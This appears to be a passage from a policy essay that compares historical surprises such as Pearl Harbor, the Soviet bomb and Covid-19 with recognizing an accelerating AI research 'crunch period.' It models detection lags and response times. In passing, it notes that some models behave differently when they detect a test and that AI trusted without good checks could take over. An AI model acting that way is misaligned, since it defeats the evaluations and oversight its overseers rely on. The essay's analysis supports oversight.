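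In March 1941, nine months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, two commanders in Hawaii wrote that a fast Japanese force might arrive without warning from intelligence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) combines their assessment with a later clue, the silence of Japan's aircraft carriers. On November 26, American listening stations picked up the last signals they attributed to the carriers. Intelligence officers then reported no indication that the fleet had left home waters, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that it was still there.

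Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated that the chance of a silent half-day was 80% if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the open Pacific, and 20% if they were near Japan's island bases in the central Pacific. By Bayes' rule, each silent half-day cut the odds that the carriers were near the islands, rather than in either of the other places, to a quarter of their previous value. This assumes that a station was working and that each half-day was independent evidence. But silence alone couldn't distinguish a fleet in home waters from one crossing the open ocean, because it was equally likely in both cases.

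Based on their own sense of history, Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a successful raid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert. On that assumption, an alert would be worthwhile whenever the probability of such a raid was above 1 in 100,000. The decision was harder than this suggests, because the same rule would have kept the fleet on alert almost every day of 1941, and crews who are always on alert train less and may stop taking alerts seriously.

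The New York Review of Books rejects Wohlstetter's explanation because no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. It argues that the United States failed to collect enough intelligence, and would have needed spies, reconnaissance flights and more codebreakers years earlier. That seems right about the exact place and time of the attack. But Washington also failed to tell the fleet's commander that Japan had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas to track American ships more precisely. On the morning of the raid, radar operators saw the planes coming, and their lieutenant told them not to worry. Better use of the existing evidence could have given the fleet some warning, even if nobody could have predicted the raid.

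The economist Thomas Schelling described another obstacle in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book. He wrote that people often fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion," and that by then it is usually too late (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. According to Burr (2009), a CIA paper dated September 20 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for one. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says the projection last appeared on August 24, but Burr cites the September 20 paper by number and date.

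American analysts' forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as they studied the question. In October 1946, with very little evidence, they expected a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 only "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most likely (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). Prewar geological surveys had led them to believe that the Soviet Union had too little usable uranium ore. They also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and German experts and already knew that a bomb could work.

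A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and this much could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The shipments gave analysts good reason to doubt their low estimate of Soviet uranium ore, but they trusted the estimate and decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore for such a large project. A 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive noted signs of a finished plutonium extraction plant, but suggested that analysts might have misread the evidence or that the plant had nothing to extract yet. Someone who is sure that a shortage of computing power will slow AI research could explain away signs of acceleration in the same way.

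The United States still found out quickly, because in 1947 it had started building a system to detect nuclear tests. On September 3, five days after the explosion, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, which triggered the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, but officials kept investigating, and this time laboratories had debris to analyze. President Truman announced the test on September 23. Although the forecast was wrong by almost four years, the United States detected and confirmed the test in less than a month.

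The CIA's director told Congress that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic test had been off by only "a few months." That was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had considered possible, but not of the date it had called most probable. The agency's October revision, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), also compared the test with the earliest date. When a forecast gives two dates, the forecaster can later judge it by whichever proved closer.

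### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, after massing forces in plain view. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed a fixed assumption, which Israelis called "the conception," that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

The assumption made it possible to dismiss almost any sign of war. Military intelligence explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive, although both were unprecedented in size. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes an October 2 assessment that opened with information about an expected major Syrian attack, then argued that Syria knew it was too weak to attack alone. On October 5, war was still rated "low probability."

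The head of military intelligence had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The army relied on this promise and had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts. His warning came at about 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack. He expected the fighting to start at 6 p.m., but it started at 2 p.m., about nine and a half hours after the warning. Prime Minister Golda Meir quickly ordered a full mobilization, and the commission praised her for it.

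An AI company that plans to add safeguards once it detects an acceleration relies on a similar promise. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not notice an acceleration until afterward. The Agranat Commission thought Israel's chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilization at the beginning of the week because of the size of the opposing forces, whatever Egypt intended. A company could likewise strengthen its security when its models become capable enough to speed up research, without waiting for proof that they have.

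But Israel's military had already raised its readiness in spring 1973, at considerable expense, although intelligence thought war unlikely. No war came, which made intelligence more credible when it again judged war unlikely in October. The commission also knew that war had then broken out, which made the warnings much easier to pick out.

### Covid-19

Cotra has compared recognizing a crunch period to the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments had unusually good public evidence in those weeks. On December 31, 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. Scientists had published the virus's genome by January 11. On January 20, the Chinese doctor Zhong Nanshan confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency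 on January 30.

The United States restricted travel from China in early February 2020 but did not declare a national emergency until March 13. Britain ordered people to stay home on March 23. Officials still didn't know how deadly the virus was or how many mild cases doctors were missing, and many hoped that travel restrictions would contain it. But waiting did great harm. If cases in an unchecked outbreak double every three days, they grow more than 16,000-fold in the 43 days between the World Health Organization's emergency declaration and the American one.

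The reaction in China depended partly on who gave the warning. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, privately warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness on December 30, 2019, and the police reprimanded him. The government did act on a warning from Zhong Nanshan, who was famous for his work during the 2003 SARS outbreak and whom it had sent to investigate.

South Korea was better prepared for COVID-19 than most countries. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, it changed its rules so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Its officials met with test makers on January 27, 2020, and approved the first commercial test on February 4. The United States had roughly the same evidence about the virus but wasn't ready to use it. The government's own test had a faulty component, and regulators didn't make it much easier for other laboratories to use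 their own tests until February 29.

### Nuclear fission

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. By spring 1939, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. But many physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium and would be impractical.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need if someone could separate it out. Their estimate of about 600 grams was too low by a factor of about 80, since the correct figure for a bare sphere is roughly 50 kilograms. But they were right that an airplane could carry the bomb, which was what mattered for policy.

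Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a short memorandum on the possibility of an atomic bomb, and their colleague Mark Oliphant passed it to a senior scientific adviser to the British government. Britain set up what became the MAUD Committee, which first met in April 1940. In July 1941, the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

The United States had set up its own uranium committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter about German research. The committee started with only $6,000 for experiments. Britain sent its findings to the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, who locked them in his safe. Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, discovered this and began lobbying American physicists. On October 9, nineteen months after the memorandum, Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, took the case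 to the president, who approved a much larger research effort.

The Allies recognized that an atomic bomb was possible, but they greatly overestimated how close Germany was to building one, and their quick response created the weapon they feared. Early recognition doesn't guarantee a wise response, and a government that recognized a crunch period early might simply try to win the race.

### The ozone layer

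In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed the damage, because manufacturers had cheap substitutes.

Broader restrictions stalled until May 1985, when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. NASA's software had flagged low readings as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British team published. The popular story that NASA missed the hole because its software threw out these readings is wrong.

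Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The strongest evidence came from research flights that were still under way that month. The first version would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century, and governments tightened it several times as the evidence improved. An agreement on AI could likewise start with modest measures and add stronger ones later, if there is time to revise it.

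### Fermi and Wilbur Wright

People who argue that no clear alarm will come for AI often cite two inventors who misjudged their own inventions. In the usual telling, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, but he produced one in 1942. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew in 1903.

The story about Fermi comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who dictated his recollections about two decades later. He remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility." When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it. Fermi gave this estimate before experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, and he soon ran such experiments himself. He thought a chain reaction was unlikely but not impossible,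 and a single success doesn't prove that 10% was a bad estimate. In another version, which circulates without a source, Fermi predicted in 1940 that fission power was 50 years away.

The Wright story has a better source, because Wilbur told it himself in a speech in Paris in 1908, though Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made the remark after a summer of disappointing glider flights. That autumn, the brothers built a wind tunnel, found the published lift data unreliable, and designed better wings from their own measurements. His forecast reflected his frustration with bad data, which he was able to replace within months.

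A reasonable forecaster can still predict a long wait just before a breakthrough. If a breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 50 years, and it is still 50 years the day before the breakthrough. People also repeat stories about failed forecasts more often than stories about accurate ones, so the well-known examples make forecasters look worse than they were. Experts have also predicted breakthroughs too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

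The Wrights also show how slowly people can recognize a breakthrough after it happens. They first flew in December 1903, but many aviation experts doubted them until they demonstrated their airplane in France in August 1908. Few people had seen the earlier flights, and the brothers kept their designs secret while they looked for buyers. AI companies now have a similar commercial reason to withhold their best evidence.

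### What separated the cases

The clearest difference between the recognized and missed surprises was whether there were measurements that other people could check. Several laboratories analyzed the Soviet debris, and NASA's satellite confirmed the ozone hole. American and Israeli intelligence had nothing comparable in 1941 or 1973, so analysts could always find an innocent explanation. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls in between because outsiders can check only part of it.

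Still, Covid and the MAUD report that sat in Briggs's safe show that someone also has to get officials to take a good measurement seriously. Oliphant and Zhong could do this because officials already trusted them. But trust can also do harm. Israel's head of military intelligence was highly respected, and his branch was the only body that evaluated intelligence for the government. The Agranat Commission thought this reliance on one source had serious consequences. Governments that rely on a single AI evaluator would run the same risk, however good the evaluator is.

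Preparation mattered most when time was short. South Korea could approve tests quickly because it had changed its rules years earlier, whereas Israel had to improvise. Small early steps, such as putting filters on weather planes, also helped because officials could take them before they were convinced. But such steps can become an excuse for doing little. In 1940, for example, the American government had a committee looking into uranium, but the committee did little.

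A rival can speed up recognition, as when British officials took two refugees' calculation seriously because they feared Germany. But having a rival mainly encourages people to build faster. No country was racing to make more CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986. The ozone treaty may be a poor guide to how easily AI companies would accept limits, because they have no substitute to sell if governments limit their main product.

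### How far to trust the comparison

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, so studying them makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose troops mass on a border in 200 crises, and war follows in 20 of them. A historian who studies only those 20 wars will find that troops massed before every one, even though an official who saw troops massing faced only a 10% chance of war.

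False alarms also get less attention than disasters, although they can be expensive. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the program in December after reports of a rare form of paralysis. Conversely, if a treaty prevents most of the damage from a real danger, as with ozone depletion, people may later wonder whether the danger was ever serious.

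An enemy's attack also differs from a gradual technical change because it begins at a definite moment. Japan kept its carriers under radio silence and Egypt disguised its preparations as an exercise, but nobody could doubt either attack once it began. A crunch period might never have a clear start. AI companies also have less reason than an attacking army to deceive everyone, although they do keep secrets, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

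Fission and ozone are closer comparisons, because scientists had to use technical evidence to argue for action before the harm was obvious. They are also the slowest cases. Cotra guesses that a crunch period might last 12 months. The American decision took longer than that, counting from the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, and the ozone treaty came more than two years after the hole was reported. Even if officials responded to AI as well as they did to these two problems, they could be too late.

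The delays in the table depend on when the count starts, and every starting date is easier to choose in hindsight.

| Case | Evidence available | Recognition or action | Delay | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered flight | First flights, December 1903 | Public demonstrations in France, August 1908 | Over 4½ years | Few witnesses, and secrecy |
| Nuclear fission | Frisch-Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | Roosevelt's approval, October 1941 | 19 months | A passive American committee |
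| Pearl Harbor | Navy's war warning, November 27, 1941 | None before the attack on December 7 | 10 days | Warnings pointed to other targets |
| Soviet bomb | Test, August 29, 1949 | Truman's announcement, September 23 | 25 days | Laboratories had to confirm the debris |
| Israel | Report of a planned Syrian attack, October 2, 1973 | Warning of war, October 6 | 4 days | A fixed assumption |
| Ozone, from the theory | Molina and Rowland, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | No observed damage until 1985 |
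| Ozone, from the measurement | Antarctic data, May 1985 | The same treaty | 28 months | International negotiation |
| Covid-19 in the US | Confirmed spread between people, January 20, 2020 | National emergency, March 13 | 53 days | Hope of containment, and too few tests |

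## The delay before recognition and the delay before action

In each historical case, officials needed time to see a change and then more time to act on it. The economist Milton Friedman drew this distinction in 1948 in writing about government responses to recessions. The time governments take to notice a recession is the recognition lag, and the time they then need to agree on a measure and wait for it to work is the response lag. Recognition alone can take a year. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced on December 1, 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

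An action is in time only if

recognition lag + response lag < window

where the window is the period in which the action would still work. Suppose research at Halden, the invented company, starts to accelerate in January, and better monitoring would keep its models under control if it were running by December. The monitoring takes four months to build. If the board recognizes the acceleration in July, it has a month to spare. If it takes until September, the same monitoring arrives in January, too late. Other actions have different windows. Better security, for example, has to come before thieves copy the model, since nobody can reliably take a copy back.

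Friedman also worried that a late measure could do harm. Government spending meant to end a recession can arrive during the recovery and cause inflation. A limit on AI research imposed after one company had pulled far ahead could keep its rivals from catching up.

### How long a change in trend takes to show

Suppose Halden's models have been gaining 15 index points a year, and then the pace increases. Each model's score varies randomly around the trend, so analysts need several scores to distinguish a steeper trend from a few lucky results.

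If they get n evenly spaced readings a year, each with a typical random error of s points, the standard error of the slope they measure after T years is about

s × √(12 / (nT³))

A common rule is to accept a change as real when it is at least two standard errors. If the slope has risen by d points a year, setting d equal to two standard errors gives

T³ = 48s² / (nd²)

With an error of 3 points, monthly readings and a rise of 15 points a year, T³ is 0.16, so T is 0.54 years, or about six and a half months. The table changes one input at a time. All inputs are illustrative.

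| What happens | Time until it shows | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace doubles | 6.5 months | 13 |
| Pace rises by half | 10.3 months | 15 |
| Pace triples | 4.1 months | 12 |
| Pace doubles, but readings are quarterly | 9.4 months | 19 |
| Pace doubles, and the random error is half as large | 4.1 months | 8 |

A smaller acceleration takes so much longer to detect that more progress happens before anyone can be sure of it. Halving the wait takes eight times as many readings. The extra readings also have to come from new models, because retesting the same model adds no information about the trend.

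The real wait could easily be longer. After six and a half months, Halden's analysts would have only about an even chance of seeing a rise of two standard errors, because random error could make the measured slope too low. They would need about eight months for an 80% chance. The calculation also treats the old slope and the date of the change as known, but METR was unsure about Anthropic's old slope.

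Analysts could cut the wait to about four months by assuming that the new trend started exactly where the old one ended, but they could then mistake a single unusually good model for a lasting acceleration. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had brought both a one-time jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast, so the assumption would have been wrong in that case. Epoch published the analysis about two years after the speed-up it identified. Other people may have noticed sooner, but a statistical test can detect a speed-up within months only if someone runs it that soon.

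In spring 2026, Todd suggested signs to watch over the next three to six months. That was sensible advice for an analyst, but watching for that long would use up a quarter to half of a 12-month window.

Internal records can reveal a speedup sooner than an index can. If Halden's logs show that experiments now take five days instead of ten, nobody has to wait for the finished models. But someone has to collect and interpret the records, and METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If it had waited for a clear acceleration before inviting METR, the answer would have come months later. On one reading of Anthropic's threshold, the delay is 118 days, which is shorter than the six and a half months in the example.

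### What determines the length of the window

The window depends heavily on how hard it is to keep improving AI software. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast AI software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort.

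Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed supply of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of AI research. If r is above one, each improvement adds more effort than the next one requires, and progress speeds up. If r is below one, progress slows down. The table shows how long software would take to become 32 times as efficient (five doublings) if the first doubling took four months.

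| r | Each later doubling | Time for all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long as the one before | More than ten years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 20 months |
| 2 | Takes about 30% less time | 11 months |

Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably above one. If so, they thought, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

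However, AI researchers would need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and Eth and Davidson considered this a major obstacle. Under Cotra's square-root rule for labor and experiments, r would have to be above two instead of one for progress on a fixed supply of chips to keep speeding up. In the last row of the table, the five doublings would then take 20 months instead of 11. Much of the disagreement about a short crunch period therefore depends on whether clever AI researchers could manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

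### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's naive extrapolation from METR's finding to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. She considered this a reasonable default, although she had not worked on METR's study or seen the unredacted report.

She compared a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity to a time warp in which each of them lives through ten days for every day outside. The time warp is much better than giving each researcher a team of ten, because teammates have to coordinate and wait for one another. She thought Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

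The amount of progress in the next year depends heavily on how quickly the acceleration compounds. Suppose Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace in October 2026. If it stays at that pace, the following 12 months will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again over those 12 months, they will bring almost three years of progress. If it doubles every four months, they will bring almost seven. Nobody knows how many years of progress at the old rate would be enough for superintelligence, so even a correct forecast of the pace would not be enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

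Cotra's argument also contains a reason for doubt. As the easy ideas run out and the human workforce grows about as fast as before, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the pace of progress. Better models might therefore hold progress at twice the old rate for a while without raising it further.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) had tried to estimate whether AI could reach what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps accelerating without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham, the lead author, and Cotra both work at METR.

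Their test follows one cycle of the loop. They estimate that doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI software, which adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to make researchers productive enough to double research effort again. This requires a productivity gain of about 15% per index point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Anthropic's staff had said in an earlier survey that AI made them four times as productive. The best public Claude model was 16 points above the one available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They thought the staff had very likely overestimated the gain, so the true figure could be lower still. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

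This framing is useful, but the comparison of 9% with 15% is sensitive to its inputs. The 15% depends on an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. With that figure and their other inputs unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. On the other hand, research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, in which case each doubling of effort produces less progress and the required gain is above 15%. OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

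By October, Anthropic's staff put the gain at 12-fold, up from fourfold in April. If the company's models had improved by about 14 points in those six months, as a doubled pace would imply, the increase works out to about 8% per point. The higher poll result therefore isn't good evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain that a real acceleration could fade because AI may improve one part of the training process very quickly and barely help with another. Suppose a training run has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the cheaper step save almost nothing. Halden's analysts would see a sharp speed-up, then a slowdown as the other step came to make up nearly all of the cost. They might declare that a crunch period had begun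 just as the speed-up ended.

Progress can also accelerate without a self-sustaining loop in software, because better models bring in money for more chips. This acceleration depends on people continuing to supply the money, power and land. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of computing power would lengthen the window, but METR found no evidence that such a shortage would significantly hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months.

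The crunch period might also start later than the acceleration does. Cotra's 12 months start when AI does all or almost all of the research, and people were still directing Anthropic's research in November 2026. If people keep directing the research for another year or two, most of the recognition lag for governments and companies could pass before the crunch period begins.

### How fast governments responded

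The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, 63 months later. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 44 months before the Commission could enforce them.

Legislators can work faster when they are frightened, but the British government was slow to regulate AI even after promising to. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. A Labour politician complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, December 2025) that the government had not introduced a bill, and blamed competing priorities.

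According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in Parliament in September 2026 after Hubinger warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safe. He had given his AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

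On November 30, Britain published a letter to Burnham from its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months." It thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

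The institute also worried about partial automation. Inc. Russia summarizes the institute's argument that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Any mistakes those systems miss could then carry over into the next generation of models. The institute acknowledged that it didn't know when or how much progress would accelerate, and that many of its figures came from the companies themselves. Shortages of computing power or data, or AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

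AISI also had some evidence of its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to less than five months. This is direct evidence that AI was improving faster at one dangerous skill, but it doesn't show why.

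Burnham responded the same day by telling a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also proposed an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls this agreement the "Manchester Compact" and makes it a priority for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

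G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, about a year after the letter. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. AISI planned to publish draft standards within weeks, but companies would be free to ignore them. Britain responded to the letter quickly, but none of the AI safety measures Burnham announced that day would have forced a company to slow down.

The United States also moved quickly on voluntary measures. On September 25, it announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a broader dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The channel can keep one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow research. The accord relies on companies to police themselves. In November, Amodei went further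 and called for mandatory testing and legal limits.

### How fast Anthropic responded

Seventy-nine days after Amodei's essay of September 12, Anthropic announced its training delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was using the pause to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. This is part of what people hope a company will do in a crunch period, but Anthropic was redirecting human staff. Cotra hoped companies would also redirect much of their AI labor, which takes longer to arrange because people need to know when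 they can trust the AI's work. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said that checking everything would slow the work down, while relying on AI without good checks could give it the power to take over.

The table compares these responses. The starting dates are debatable, and several of the measures had not taken full effect by the end date.

| Response | Count starts | Count ends | Time | Who could enforce it |
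| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers for general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 months | European Commission |
| White House accord | Amodei's essay, September 12, 2026 | Signing, September 29 | 17 days | Nobody |
| Anthropic's training delay | The same essay | Announcement, November 30 | 79 days | Anthropic |
| Manchester Compact | AISI's letter, November 30, 2026 | Planned summit, November 2027 | About 12 months | Not yet decided |

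If recognition takes six and a half months of a 12-month window, five and a half months remain to respond. In that time, a company can delay a training run, and governments can sign a voluntary accord. A law that takes as long as the AI Act would arrive years late. In an emergency, governments might pass a short law within months, but they would still need inspectors and a way to check compliance.

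### Waiting for proof or acting on early signs

Waiting for proof reduces the number of false alarms. Pausing for a false alarm holds back useful products and medical research, and lets less careful rivals catch up. Amodei said that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that paused for six weeks after each of four false alarms could lose about half a year, and its staff would probably take the fifth alarm less seriously.

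The formula for detecting a change gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. If Halden acted when the measured rise in its slope reached one standard error instead of two, it would detect a doubling after about four months rather than six and a half, using the same illustrative inputs. But if progress were steady, random error would cause a false alarm on about 16% of independent checks, compared with 2% under the stricter rule.

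Suppose Halden's reviews amount to two independent checks a year, and each alarm delays training by six weeks. Over ten years of steady progress, the company would lose about 19 weeks to false alarms under the looser rule and about three under the stricter one. By choosing the looser rule, it would give up about 16 weeks of ordinary research to get ten more weeks of warning of any acceleration. With a 50% chance of an acceleration in that decade, the looser rule would be the better choice if an extra week of warning was worth more than about three weeks of ordinary research.

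That seems like a good trade if the warning could help prevent a catastrophe, but only if Halden would use the extra weeks well. It is a much worse trade if an alarm leads to a long pause or a panic. The harm also depends on how others react. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Other news could have moved them, but investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster.

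Early action makes most sense for measures that take a long time to prepare. A government can't hire and train a team of inspectors in a week, but it can order a company to report its test scores fairly quickly once it has the legal power to do so. It should start hiring inspectors while the evidence is still weak, and can wait for better evidence before imposing the most expensive limits. In ordinary policy, officials often do the reverse because they don't want to pay for inspectors until they are sure they need them.

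### Committing in advance

Friedman proposed dealing with policy lags by relying more on fixed rules, so that officials wouldn't have to recognize each problem and argue about a response. Unemployment insurance works partly this way. When people lose their jobs, payments rise under rules that legislators passed earlier, whether or not anyone has declared a recession.

An AI law could likewise require a company to slow down as soon as its measured pace doubled. This would avoid an argument about what to do, but measuring the change would still take time. It would also leave less room for useful judgment. If Halden's pace doubled for two months because of a growth spurt like the one in training costs, the law might impose a delay just as progress was slowing.

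A more ambitious proposal is for the United States to promise now to pause advanced AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion appears to be starting. A panel of leading experts would decide when to begin the pause, guided by technical benchmarks and economic data. During the month, governments would meet to negotiate treaties on AI and on other problems that very fast technological progress could create, such as new weapons and threats to democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own AI development and did not try to steal American models.

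The declaration would turn a gradual change into a definite event that politicians could respond to. The pause would also come when the evidence was better than it is now and AI could help the delegates with their work. If the American lead over China is six to 12 months, a one-month pause would use up only about 8% to 17% of it.

But a month is very little time to negotiate several treaties, so governments would have to draft most of the terms beforehand. The United States might also break its promise if it thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage, and other governments would have little power to stop it. If takeoff lasted only weeks, the panel might not finish in time. If it lasted many years, ordinary negotiations would probably be enough.

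The panel could also declare an intelligence explosion that never came. One unnecessary month-long pause would be tolerable, but the panel would have more trouble persuading governments the next time. Fear of a false alarm could also lead the panel to keep waiting for better evidence. Fixed review dates, with a published vote and reasons each time, would at least make it harder for the panel to put off deciding.
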